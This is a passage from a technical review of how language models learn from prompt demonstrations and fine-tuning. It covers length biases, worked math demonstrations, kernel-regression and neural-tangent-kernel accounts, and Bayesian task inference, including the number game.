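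Models can learn the form of an answer separately from its content. When the labels for reviews were "very positive" and "very negative", three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters began their answers with "very" at a probability of 74% to 98%, whichever label the demonstrations favoured. The probability that "positive" came next was at least 80% after eight "very positive" demonstrations, even for negative reviews, and at most 17% after eight "very negative" ones. Repeated formatting can have this effect through the token co-occurrence reinforcement described earlier.

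### When the length of the input predicts the answer

Demonstrations can also suggest a rule that nobody intended. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, selected demonstrations from seven two-label datasets so that input length predicted the label. For a prompt with 16 demonstrations, they took the eight longest examples of one label and the eight shortest of the other. Every label was correct, so a model could use either meaning or length to predict it.

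To find out whether the models relied on meaning or length, Schoch and Ji sorted the test items into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each label separately. Compared with randomly chosen demonstrations, accuracy fell on items whose length didn't match the demonstrations for their label. A model that relied on meaning would have recognised long paraphrases about as well even if the demonstrations had paired "paraphrase" with short inputs. The length bias appeared in all five models tested, which had 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, but its strength varied with the dataset.

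The length bias generally became visible at about eight demonstrations and grew as the researchers added more, up to 32. Adding demonstrations therefore doesn't help if they all share the same accidental pattern, because they give the model more evidence for the wrong rule. On one dataset, an average length difference of about three words between examples with different labels was enough to produce the bias. Among OPT models from 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, the bias had no consistent relation to model size.

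Demonstrations could also counteract a length bias that came from training. Schoch and Ji fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with low-rank adapters on 200 examples chosen in the same way, which made its answers depend on length. The bias largely disappeared when they put 16 randomly chosen demonstrations in the prompt. Demonstrations with the opposite pairing of length and label produced a bias in the other direction. The random demonstrations worked better because they didn't connect length with either label.

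### Worked solutions on mathematical problems

Many demonstrations for mathematical problems include a worked solution. Earlier models often answered without reasoning, and worked solutions prompted them to write a chain of thought first. More recent models usually do this without being shown, which changes what they can gain from the demonstrations.

In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The researchers extracted each final answer with a follow-up prompt so that an unusual layout would not count as a mistake.

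| Model | No demonstrations | 1 human-written | 8 human-written | 16 human-written | 8 written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 72.3 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6 | 86.9 | 86.4 | 84.5 | 89.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3 | 78.0 | 79.8 | 79.3 | 75.8 |

Mathstral, which Mistral trained for mathematics, lost more than ten points with human-written solutions but almost nothing with eight of its own. Both prompts contained demonstrations, so the style of the solutions probably explains the difference. However, the researchers kept only the model's solutions that reached the right answer, which may have favoured easier problems. Llama, the model with the least training in mathematical reasoning, gained about twelve points from eight human-written solutions. But it did slightly better, at 81.4%, with no demonstrations and the phrase "Let's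 think step by step" at the start of its response, so most of the gain came from prompting it to reason before answering.

A stricter scoring method makes the demonstrations look much more useful than they were. The human-written solutions end with four hash signs and a number, and one scoring program accepted only answers in that layout. Under that program, Qwen's accuracy rose from 3.0% with one demonstration to 81.1% with 16. Scoring the same solutions with the follow-up prompt gave 86.9% and 84.5%. Qwen was learning the layout, while its mathematics got slightly worse. With only one demonstration, adding an instruction that stated the layout reduced the share of invalid answers from 96.5% to 0.7%.

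In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found and corrected a similar scoring problem. They tested instruction-trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. For most of the recent models, accuracy with eight worked demonstrations was about the same as with none, or lower. Older or weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, improved substantially, presumably because the demonstrations supplied reasoning steps that these models didn't reliably produce on their own.

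### Models trained to reason at length

Worked demonstrations caused much larger losses in models trained to write long chains of thought. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested five such models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems from a collection of 114,000 and put them in the prompt with full solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model at the time.

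| Test | Change with 1 demonstration | Change with 3 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | down about 6 to 16 points | down by as much as 35 points |
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science questions | down 1 to 5 points | down 4 to 8 points |

AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so a six-point drop is about two problems. But every model's scores fell on both tests, and they fell further with more demonstrations. Two of the models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's own solutions, so an unfamiliar style probably doesn't explain their lower scores.

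Wang and colleagues blame two kinds of error: models copy steps from problems that only look similar, and they fail to adapt a useful method. In one case, the demonstration has a rule against certain pairs of neighbours, and the question is about seating plans in which nobody has neighbours on both sides. The model should have ruled out three occupied chairs in a row, but it ruled out any two in a row.

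Wang and colleagues' main example of copying is less convincing. The question is about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model reused an idea from the demonstration, splitting the digits into two groups that each add up to 18. This step is correct, though Wang and colleagues treat it as a mistake. Divisibility by 11 requires the sums of alternate digits to differ by a multiple of 11. The digits add up to 36, so the difference must be even, and it can't exceed 16. It must therefore be zero, which makes each sum 18. The model may have reached this step for a bad reason, but the step can't have caused a wrong answer.

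A further experiment provides better evidence that the demonstrations interfere with the answer. Wang and colleagues let two of the models reason with a demonstration in the prompt, then removed it before the models wrote the final answer. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but accuracy stayed below the level without demonstrations, so the demonstration had probably harmed the reasoning too.

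In another procedure, the model compares the worked example with the new problem, writes down what carries over, and then solves the new problem without seeing the worked solution. On AIME, this raised the 14-billion-parameter version of R1 from 50% to 54%, and GPT-4.1 from 34% to 48%. Some of the gain comes from the additional computation. Taking the most common of three independent answers, with no demonstrations, raised the R1 model to 51.3%.

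### Distraction, imitation or neglect

These studies offer three explanations for why worked demonstrations don't help strong models. Pushkin and colleagues argue that adapting to a given style and layout distracts a model from the problem. Wang and colleagues say the model imitates the wrong steps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that strong models largely ignore the demonstrations. They found that replacing half of the tokens in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B, and that Qwen2.5-7B paid little attention to the demonstrations while answering.

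A model that ignored its demonstrations would keep the same accuracy, so neglect can't explain the 16-point drop on AIME or why Mathstral does better with its own solutions than with human-written ones. Demonstrations can also change a model's answers without changing its accuracy. Cheng and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-8B made almost the same number of errors on GSM8K with eight demonstrations as with none, but only about half of the errors were on the same problems. This shows that the demonstrations affected what the model wrote, but not that it used the worked solutions, since small changes to a prompt can alter individual answers.

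The explanations probably apply to different cases. A style mismatch best fits Mathstral's results, because changing who wrote the solutions removed nearly all of the loss. Copying from similar problems is more plausible in the experiments with reasoning models, where the researchers retrieved close matches. The much longer prompts may also have contributed there. None of these experiments tested a 2026 frontier model.

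Some developers have advised against worked demonstrations for their reasoning models. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advised users in 2025 to avoid chain-of-thought prompts. DeepSeek warned that demonstrations might lower R1's performance and evaluated the model without them. This advice concerns how a model should reason. Short demonstrations can still be useful for showing the form of an answer, provided that they vary in features that shouldn't affect that form, such as input length.

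## Predicting by similarity to the examples

In many of the results so far, an example has the most influence on inputs that resemble it. A simple mathematical rule describes much of this. Each example moves the output for a new input towards the example's answer, by an amount that depends on how similar the new input is to the example's input, as measured by a function called the kernel. The rule takes one form for demonstrations in a prompt and another for fine-tuning, and the two forms can give very different predictions for an input far from every example.

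### Averaging the demonstrated answers

Suppose a prompt has demonstrations with inputs $x_i$ and numerical answers $y_i$. For a query $x$, the kernel average is

$$\hat{y}(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, y_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}$$

Each answer's weight is the similarity between its input and the query, divided by the total similarity so that the weights add up to one. Statisticians have used this formula, called the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, since 1964.

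Take the demonstrations (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), which follow the rule "double the number". A common choice of kernel is the Gaussian, $K(x, x_i) = e^{-(x-x_i)^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $\sigma$ is its width. With a width of 1, the query 2.5 has a similarity of 0.32 to the first input and 0.88 to each of the others, so the prediction is

$$\frac{0.32 \times 2 + 0.88 \times 4 + 0.88 \times 6}{0.32 + 0.88 + 0.88} \approx 4.5$$

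The rule gives 5. For the query 10, all three similarities are tiny, but the similarity to 3 is about 1,800 times the next largest. The prediction is therefore almost exactly 6, while the rule gives 20. Changing the width helps with some queries but not with this one:

| Query | Correct answer | Width 0.5 | Width 1 | Width 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
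| 10 | 20 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

No width can help, because a kernel average never leaves the range of the demonstrated answers. To prove this, write $w_i$ for the share of the total similarity that belongs to demonstration $i$. These shares are never negative and add up to one, so if every answer lies between $m$ and $M$, then

$$m = \sum_i w_i m \;\le\; \sum_i w_i y_i \;\le\; \sum_i w_i M = M$$

The same argument applies to labels. If we represent each label as a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else, a label that appears in no demonstration gets a score of zero.

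Attention does a very similar calculation. A head compares a vector for the current position (also called a query, $q$) with a vector for each earlier position (a key, $k_i$), and weights each position in proportion to $e^{q \cdot k_i}$. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) shows that this is exactly a Gaussian kernel average when all the vectors have length one. The squared distance between two such vectors is $2 - 2\,q \cdot k_i$, so

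$$e^{-\|q-k_i\|^2/2\sigma^2} = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\, e^{q \cdot k_i/\sigma^2}$$

and the factor $e^{-1/\sigma^2}$ cancels when the weights are divided by their total. A head that compares the query with the demonstrated inputs and brings in only their answers therefore computes a kernel average.

*Test-time regression* (2025) calls this kind of attention locally constant. Such attention treats the answer as the same everywhere near the query, so it can't follow a trend. *Local Linear Attention* (2025) develops an alternative that fits a line near the query. The three demonstrations above lie on one line, so a fitted line would give 20 for the query 10.

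### Rebuilding a model's answers from its attention

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, tested whether a trained language model makes predictions in this way. They used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 448 attention heads. For each head, they recorded the highest attention from the final position to any token in each demonstration. They then averaged the demonstrated labels, using these values as the similarity weights, and checked whether the label with the most weight matched the model's own answer. On film reviews, the best head matched it 89.2% of the time. In a comparison across six classification tasks, the best head for each task matched between 63% and 86% of the answers.

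This is moderate evidence. Two of the six tasks classify film reviews and three classify tweets, mostly with two possible labels, so a head would often agree with the model by chance. Picking the best of 448 heads raises the measured agreement further. Agreement also doesn't show that the head caused the answer. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced in more recent models is better evidence of causation, because replacing a demonstration's sentence changed the preferred label.

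The results for MNLI, a task with three labels, can't all be correct if they come from the same test items. Han and colleagues report that GPT-J was right on 38.3% of items and that averaging labels with the best head's weights was right on 97.4%. Two sets of answers with those accuracies can agree on at most 41% of items, but the reported agreement is 63%.

Accuracy depends heavily on how similarity is measured. When Han and colleagues took similarities from two standard sentence encoders instead of GPT-J's attention, the label average was right on 50% and 52% of film reviews, compared with 79% using the best head. The heads that rebuilt the answers well tended to attend to demonstrations that GPT-J would continue in much the same way as the query, although the correlation was weak. The model can therefore treat two inputs as similar when a person or another program would not.

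A kernel average helps explain why retrieving demonstrations similar to the query often improves accuracy. It also suggests that retrieval can do harm when a problem that looks similar but needs a different method gets the most weight, as may have happened in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

Han and colleagues also prove that as the number of demonstrations grows, the ideal prediction approaches a kernel average, apart from an error that depends on how far the task departs from the pretraining text. They assume that this text comes from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are random processes with an unobserved state that determines what comes next. However, the kernel in their theorem can take negative values, so the proof that predictions stay within the demonstrated range doesn't apply to it.

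Two effects don't fit the formula, as Han and colleagues acknowledge. A kernel average ignores the order of the demonstrations, but order mattered a lot in Liu's experiments with "cat" and "dog" labels. An average of random labels also carries almost no information about the right answer, but random labels lowered the scores of the models in Min and colleagues' study, which included GPT-J, by only a few points on average. Label averaging can therefore be only part of what GPT-J does.

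### How training sets the width of attention

A kernel's width determines how many demonstrations substantially influence the answer. To study how a single attention head acquires its width, Collins, Parulekar and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Transformers*, 2024) trained one on many small regression problems, each with its own function and slightly noisy answers.

If the functions are nearly flat, distant demonstrations are as informative as close ones, and averaging over all of them cancels the noise. If the functions change quickly, distant demonstrations are misleading, so the head should use only the nearest. For two families of functions, Collins and colleagues proved that the best possible head balances these effects. Its attention narrows as $nL^2/s^2$ grows, where $n$ is the number of demonstrations in each prompt, $L$ is the steepest slope the functions can have and $s^2$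 is the noise variance.

On new problems, the trained heads averaged the answers in the prompt's demonstrations over the same width they had learned in training. In one experiment, with 200 demonstrations per prompt, heads trained on straight, kinked or wavy functions did about equally well on one another's problems, as long as the steepest slope was the same. Heads trained on wavy functions ten times flatter or ten times steeper than the test functions did badly, even though the general shape was the same.

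Training can also determine which differences between inputs affect the head's predictions. When the answers depended on only two directions in a ten-dimensional input space, the head learned to ignore the other eight. This helps it predict well from a few demonstrations if the next task depends on the same two directions, but if the task depends on one of the others, the head will treat inputs that need different answers as nearly identical.

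Collins and colleagues analysed one layer with one head. They note that deeper models are harder to study, because each layer changes the inputs that the next one compares.

### How models get outside the range

The bound applies to whatever a head averages, which in a language model is rarely just the demonstrated answer. Each position passes on a value vector, a learned transformation of everything the model has computed there. Suppose an early layer has divided each demonstrated answer by its input. All three values are then 2, so any weighted average of them is also 2. A later layer can multiply this by the query 10 to get 20. The bound still holds, but the head is now averaging something the demonstrations have in common. The function-vector heads mentioned earlier may play a similar role.

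A model can also enlarge an average after computing it. *Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (2026) does this in regression models that use attention to combine a sample's features. It amplifies the difference between the attention-weighted average and the plain average, so the result can fall outside the range of the values being averaged. For the query 10 in the example, the plain average of the answers is 4 and the attention-weighted average is 6. Multiplying the difference by eight and adding it to the plain average gives the correct answer, 20, but the right multiplier depends on the query, so a model would have to learn how to choose it.

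For labels, the last step of a classifier loosens the bound a little. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) describes a one-layer transformer that multiplies the label average by a learned number and then converts the scores into probabilities. If the average is 0.7, 0.3 and 0 for three labels and the multiplier is 5, the probabilities are 86%, 12% and 3%. The top label gets a higher probability than its share of the average, and the label that never appeared gets some probability but can't be the most likely.

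Language models can predict labels that don't appear in their examples. In Liu's experiments, Qwen3-8B gave a high probability to the missing label "dog", which an average of the demonstrated labels couldn't produce.

In longer answers, a model can also combine parts of different demonstrations into an answer that isn't in the prompt, because it computes new attention weights for every token. In the invented language, it can give most weight to one demonstration when it writes -or and to another when it writes -nak.

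### The effect of one training step

Dragutinović and colleagues also found that the attention calculation in their one-layer transformer is equivalent to one step of training on the demonstrations with a Gaussian kernel, starting from a model that has no preference among the labels. The step size depends on how close the demonstrations are to the query. When they trained such transformers on artificial classification problems, the results closely matched this calculation.

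Fine-tuning takes many such steps on the model's actual weights, and each step also shifts the outputs for other inputs, which depend on the same weights. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, analyse this effect step by step. After one step on the input $x$ with the answer $y$, the log-probabilities at another input $x'$ change by

$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, A(x')\, K(x', x)\, G(x, y)$$

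For a single next token, the terms are as follows:

- $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.
- $G(x, y)$ is the error at $x$. It lists the probability that the model gives to each possible token, minus 1 for the correct token.
- $K(x', x)$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It measures how far the weights that affect the model's scores at $x$ also affect its scores at $x'$. As a formula it is $\nabla_\theta z(x')\, \nabla_\theta z(x)^\top$, where $z$ is the list of scores before the model converts them into probabilities and $\theta$ stands for the weights.
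- $A(x') = I - \mathbf{1}\pi(x')^\top$ subtracts the average change at $x'$, weighted by the current probabilities, so that the probabilities still add up to one.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) derives the equation from the chain rule. The training step changes the weights by $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta z(x)^\top G(x, y)$. Multiplying this by $\nabla_\theta z(x')$ gives the change in the scores at $x'$, and $A(x')$ converts that change into a change in log-probabilities. The approximation leaves out terms of order $\eta^2$, which are small when the learning rate is small.

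Training on an answer to one input can make that answer more likely on other inputs. Suppose that the possible tokens are "yes", "no" and "maybe", and the model gives them 20%, 50% and 30% on the training input, where "yes" is correct. The error is (−0.8, 0.5, 0.3). Suppose also that the learning rate times the kernel is 0.1 for each token, and that one token's score doesn't affect another's. On a second input, where the model gives "yes" 10%, "no" 60% and "maybe" 30%, the scores change by 0.08, −0.05 and −0.03. Subtracting the weighted average of these changes gives a rise in the probability of "yes" from 10% to about 11.2%. With a kernel a tenth as large, it would rise only to about 10.1%. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer to the second input, so "yes" becomes more likely there even if it is wrong.

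Ren demonstrates this with a network that recognises handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 made the network more likely to answer "4" for an image of a 9, which has a similar shape, and hardly changed its answer for a 0. Further training on the full set of digits gradually removed this side effect, because the set also contained correctly labelled 9s. A small fine-tuning set may not contain examples that correct such side effects.

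In a language model, the input to each prediction includes the answer written so far, so the kernel compares positions within whole sequences. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could cause some hallucinations, in which a model uses phrases or facts from its training answer to one question when answering another. In their experiments, the probability that a small model would answer one training question with the response to another kept rising during fine-tuning. They also found that two texts written by the same model can be close under the kernel even when their meanings are unrelated.

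*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the equation to another side effect, over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that resemble them. The analysis covers only the first token of the response, which keeps the calculation manageable.

### Adding up many steps

If the kernel stays the same throughout training, the effects of all the steps add up to a simple formula. For a model with a single numerical output,

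$$f(x') = f_0(x') + \sum_i \alpha_i\, K(x', x_i)$$

where $f_0$ is the pretrained model and training chooses the numbers $\alpha_i$ to fit the examples. This is a kernel regression. It resembles the kernel average, but nothing divides the sum by the total similarity, and the $\alpha_i$ aren't the demonstrated answers. The result can therefore leave the range of those answers.

In the doubling example, a model that initially outputs 0 for every number can be trained until it fits the three demonstrations exactly. With a fixed Gaussian kernel of width 1, the trained model gives 5.4 for the query 2.5 and practically 0 for the query 10. It keeps its pretrained answer for 10 because the similarity between 10 and every example is close to zero. The kernel average gave 6 for 10 because it depends only on relative similarity.

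A different kernel gives a different result. In the model $f(x) = \theta x$, which has one weight, the gradient is $x$ and the kernel is $x'x$. An example's influence then grows with the size of the new input. Training leads to $\theta = 2$, and the model correctly answers 20. Fine-tuning doesn't have to stay close to its examples, then, but how far it reaches depends on a kernel that the architecture and pretraining have largely determined. (Measurements of how fine-tuned behaviour changes with distance come later.)

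### When the kernel stays fixed

Earlier theory showed that the kernel stays constant in extremely wide networks that start from suitable random weights. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so it needs a separate test. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) sets two conditions. The model's outputs must change almost linearly as the weights change, and the gradients must stay close to their values before training.

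They tested RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words and has about 125 million parameters, on 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They turned each task into a sentence with a blank, such as "This is ___" after a film review. Kernel regression came close to the accuracy of fine-tuning on 12 tasks, and fine-tuning consistently met both conditions on 8. Their thresholds were fairly generous, since the linear approximation passed if it achieved at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

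The table compares accuracy in per cent on three of the tasks, with 64 examples per label.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Kernel regression |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

Malladi and colleagues think the approximation works when the new task resembles pretraining, because the model needs to change only slightly. On the question task, the prompt was just a colon, which gave the model little indication of what to do. Replacing the fill-in-the-blank format with a new classifier also widened the gap between fine-tuning and kernel regression, to as much as 16 percentage points on tasks where it had been at most 3. Kernel regression did well at sorting news by topic, but the best fine-tuning runs with Adam, a standard training method, didn't meet the conditions,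 perhaps because they used a high learning rate.

Low-rank adapters should preserve the kernel approximation where it already holds, because Malladi and colleagues proved that an adapter of high enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. The proof does not cover tasks on which the kernel changes during training.

Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to keep fine-tuning close to its linear approximation by penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights. They prove a limit on how far the fine-tuned model's outputs can differ from those of the linear version. The worse the pretrained model fits the new examples, the stronger the penalty must be to guarantee this limit throughout training. This is consistent with the idea that small changes are easier to approximate.

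The main experiments again used RoBERTa-base, this time with rank-8 adapters. When the task was to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a fairly strong penalty reduced the distance between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the linear version's from 1.47 to 1.12, while accuracy stayed close to 80%. The strongest penalty reduced the distance only slightly more, to 1.06, and accuracy fell to 74.6%. On film reviews, the distance was 2.79 without a penalty, rose to 3.40 with a weak one and fell to 1.71 with the strongest.

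The title overstates these results. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show that a penalty can make fine-tuning more nearly linear, but ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty. Their proofs also assume a simpler training method and error measure than the experiments used, and the models tested are very small by 2026 standards. In larger models, greater width may not be enough to make the approximation hold. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports that a simplified form of attention doesn't settle into a fixed kernel at realistic sizes, and that ordinary softmax attention fails differently, with its kernel collapsing to a single direction.

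When the kernel changes, the one-step equation still applies to each step, but the initial similarities alone are not enough to predict the outcome of a long training run. Ren relies on a weaker assumption, that the ranking of which inputs affect each other most stays fairly stable. In the digit network, the kernel's size changed considerably during training, but the ranking mostly held after an unsettled early period. An early measurement could therefore still indicate which inputs a new example was likely to affect, though not by how much.

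## How the tasks seen in pretraining limit what a few examples can teach

Another account of in-context learning gives pretraining a larger role than shaping the kernel. In this account, a model is trained on many tasks in pretraining, and the demonstrations in a prompt only help it infer which of those tasks to perform. No number of demonstrations would then teach it a task that pretraining didn't include.

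### Inferring the task from the demonstrations

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a document usually keeps to one pattern. A short biography, for example, often gives a name, a nationality and then an occupation. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the pattern from the text so far. If a prompt lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then stops after "Marie Curie was", the same inference leads to "Polish", because each line puts the name before the nationality as a biography would, even though the prompt doesn't look like one.

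If $\theta$ stands for a pattern, or concept, the probability of an answer $y$ is

$$p(y \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})$$

Each concept makes its own prediction, and the model averages these predictions by how probable each concept is given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies that probability:

$$p(\theta \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta)\; p(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\text{prompt} \mid \theta')\; p(\theta')}$$

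The prior $p(\theta)$ is the concept's probability before the prompt, which here means its share of the pretraining documents. If a concept was absent from pretraining, its prior is zero, so the numerator is zero for every prompt and an ideal reasoner of this kind can never choose it. As the demonstrations accumulate, the reasoner typically becomes more confident in whichever known concept fits them best, even if that concept is wrong.

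A very small prior is much less of a problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?*, compare this reasoner with one that knows the right concept $\theta^*$ from the start. The right concept is one term of the average, so the reasoner gives the demonstrated answers at least $p(\theta^*)$ times the probability that the right concept gives them. Taking logarithms and dividing by the number of demonstrations $t$, the average shortfall in log-probability per answer is at most

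$$\frac{\ln\left(1/p(\theta^*)\right)}{t}$$

If the prior is one in a million, the bound is 1.4 with 10 demonstrations and 0.14 with 100. It grows without limit as the prior approaches zero.

Xie and colleagues proved that predictions become optimal as demonstrations accumulate, provided that the prompt's concept is among those in pretraining and is distinct enough from the others. They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial text generated from five concepts. A four-layer transformer learned from demonstrations of those five concepts, but not from demonstrations of five new ones, even when given 64. It also failed when its training text contained only one concept, presumably because it never had to infer which concept applied. Only the four-layer network was tested on new concepts, and even on familiar ones it was right only 60% of the time with 64 demonstrations,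 compared with 85% for a 16-layer version.

### The number game

The same calculation explains how a few examples can strongly favour one rule when several fit. The standard illustration is a game from Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*. A computer program accepts only the numbers up to 100 that fit a hidden rule. The player sees a few accepted numbers, chosen at random, and judges which others the program would accept.

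Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. They fit "even numbers", which has 50 members, and "powers of two", which has 6 (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64). If each example is a random draw from the members of a rule $h$, any particular number has a probability of $1/|h|$, where $|h|$ is the number of members. Four draws have a probability of $1/|h|^4$, so the examples favour powers of two by

$$\left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^4 \approx 4{,}800 \text{ to } 1$$

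A single example favours the smaller rule by only about 8 to 1, but the preference strengthens with each additional example. This preference for the smallest rule that fits is called the size principle.

The final odds also depend on the priors. A learner who initially considers "even numbers" 900 times as likely as "powers of two" would still favour powers of two by about 5 to 1 after the four examples. But if the prior for powers of two is zero, the learner would never consider them, however many examples it saw.

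The size principle also favours rules narrower than "powers of two". "Powers of two except 4 and 32" has only four members, so the examples are five times more likely under it than under all powers of two. The rule that accepts only the examples always has the highest likelihood, so a learner without priors would choose it and never accept a new number. To generalise from the examples to 4 and 32, a learner needs a prior that makes such contrived rules improbable.

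Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate how likely 30 other numbers were to belong with the examples they had seen. When the only example was 16, they gave most numbers similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers such as 8 and 17. When the examples were 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two high and other numbers low, with few ratings in between. When the examples were 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, the ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples.

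A Bayesian model with 5,083 possible rules reproduced all three patterns and accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. That fell to 74% without the size principle, and to 47% when the model used only the rule with the highest likelihood instead of averaging over rules. Averaging also explains how one learner can seem to use similarity in one case and a rule in another. When many overlapping rules remain plausible, their average declines smoothly with distance, much like a kernel, but it becomes practically identical to a single rule when that rule is far more probable than the rest.

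People may be less decisive than the odds of 4,800 to 1 suggest. *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) reports that after seeing the same four numbers, people still find other even numbers such as 24 plausible but consider odd numbers extremely unlikely.

### When the examples are not random draws

These odds assume that the examples come at random from the numbers that fit the rule. If someone instead picks four numbers without regard to the rule, the chance of picking those numbers is the same under every rule. If the program then accepts all four, "even numbers" and "powers of two" explain the result equally well, so the odds between them stay equal to the prior odds, however many more powers of two are tested this way.

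How strongly examples favour a narrow rule depends on whether they were drawn at random from those that fit the rule, as the series 2-4-6 from Wason's experiment shows. With whole numbers up to 100, 96 series rise in steps of two, while 161,700 rise by any amounts. One randomly drawn series that rises by twos therefore favours the narrower rule by about 1,700 to 1, and three favour it by almost 5 billion to 1. But Wason chose 2-4-6 himself, and his participants chose the later series. If a participant proposes 8-10-12 because it fits a guess, its acceptance doesn't favour the narrower rule.

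The examples in a prompt are rarely chosen at random either. Someone who wants to sort every kind of customer message might supply four complaints about late deliveries because those were at hand. A learner that treats them as a random sample will conclude that the task concerns only late deliveries. It can avoid this mistake by ignoring how the examples were chosen, but then it will also miss shared features that are meant to be informative.

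### Language models in the number game

Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences*, gave the game to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used 146 sets of one to four numbers, each compatible with at least two rules, and asked about every number up to 100. With a plain prompt, the models showed little preference for the smallest rule, and only GPT-4o's preference increased slightly with three or four examples. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" to 85% of the questions, compared with 24% for people, so the errors didn't come from staying too close to the examples.

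GPT-4o behaved much more like people when the prompt listed properties of each number, such as that 64 is even and a power of two. The list added almost no facts that the model lacked, so it probably helped by making the candidate rules explicit. The prompt also listed the properties of the number in question, so the model might have just compared two lists, but two worked examples that each named a shared property had a similar effect on GPT-4o without any such list.

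OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, made the opposite error. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested it on 255 sets of numbers. After a single example, it accepted little besides that number, whereas people also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a property with it. With four examples, its answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were. Of the versions of the Bayesian model that Bazigaran and Sohn fitted to o1-mini's answers, the best fit came from one that uses no priors and selects the rule with the highest likelihood, which after one example is the rule containing only that number.

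These two studies don't show a general tendency to be too narrow or too broad, and both used models that are old by 2026 standards. There is also evidence that language models aren't strictly Bayesian. When the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian reasoner's current prediction must equal the average of the predictions it expects to make after one more example. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a study in which large language models violated this condition. The strong effect of order in Liu's "cat" and "dog" prompts is also hard to reconcile with strict Bayesian inference.

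### How many pretraining tasks are enough?

Nobody can list the tasks in a language model's pretraining text, so researchers train small networks on tasks they generate themselves. Raventós, Paul and colleagues used linear functions in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). Each task is a list of eight numbers, $w$, and each prompt contains up to 16 inputs $x_j$ with answers $y_j = w \cdot x_j$ plus noise. They trained on a fixed collection of $M$ tasks drawn at random.

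They compared the trained networks with two ideal predictors. One is the Bayesian reasoner that considers only the $M$ training tasks. It estimates the current task as

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The better a training task fits the examples, the more weight it gets. Like a kernel average, this estimate can't leave the range of what it averages, which here is the training tasks. The other predictor is ridge regression, which allows for every possible $w$ and is the best possible method for new tasks drawn in the same way.

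An eight-layer transformer trained on up to about 64 tasks closely matched the Bayesian predictor, doing very well on its training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, further training on the same tasks brought its predictions closer to those of the Bayesian predictor. Above the threshold, further training brought them closer to those of ridge regression, and the transformer solved new tasks about as well as the ideal method.

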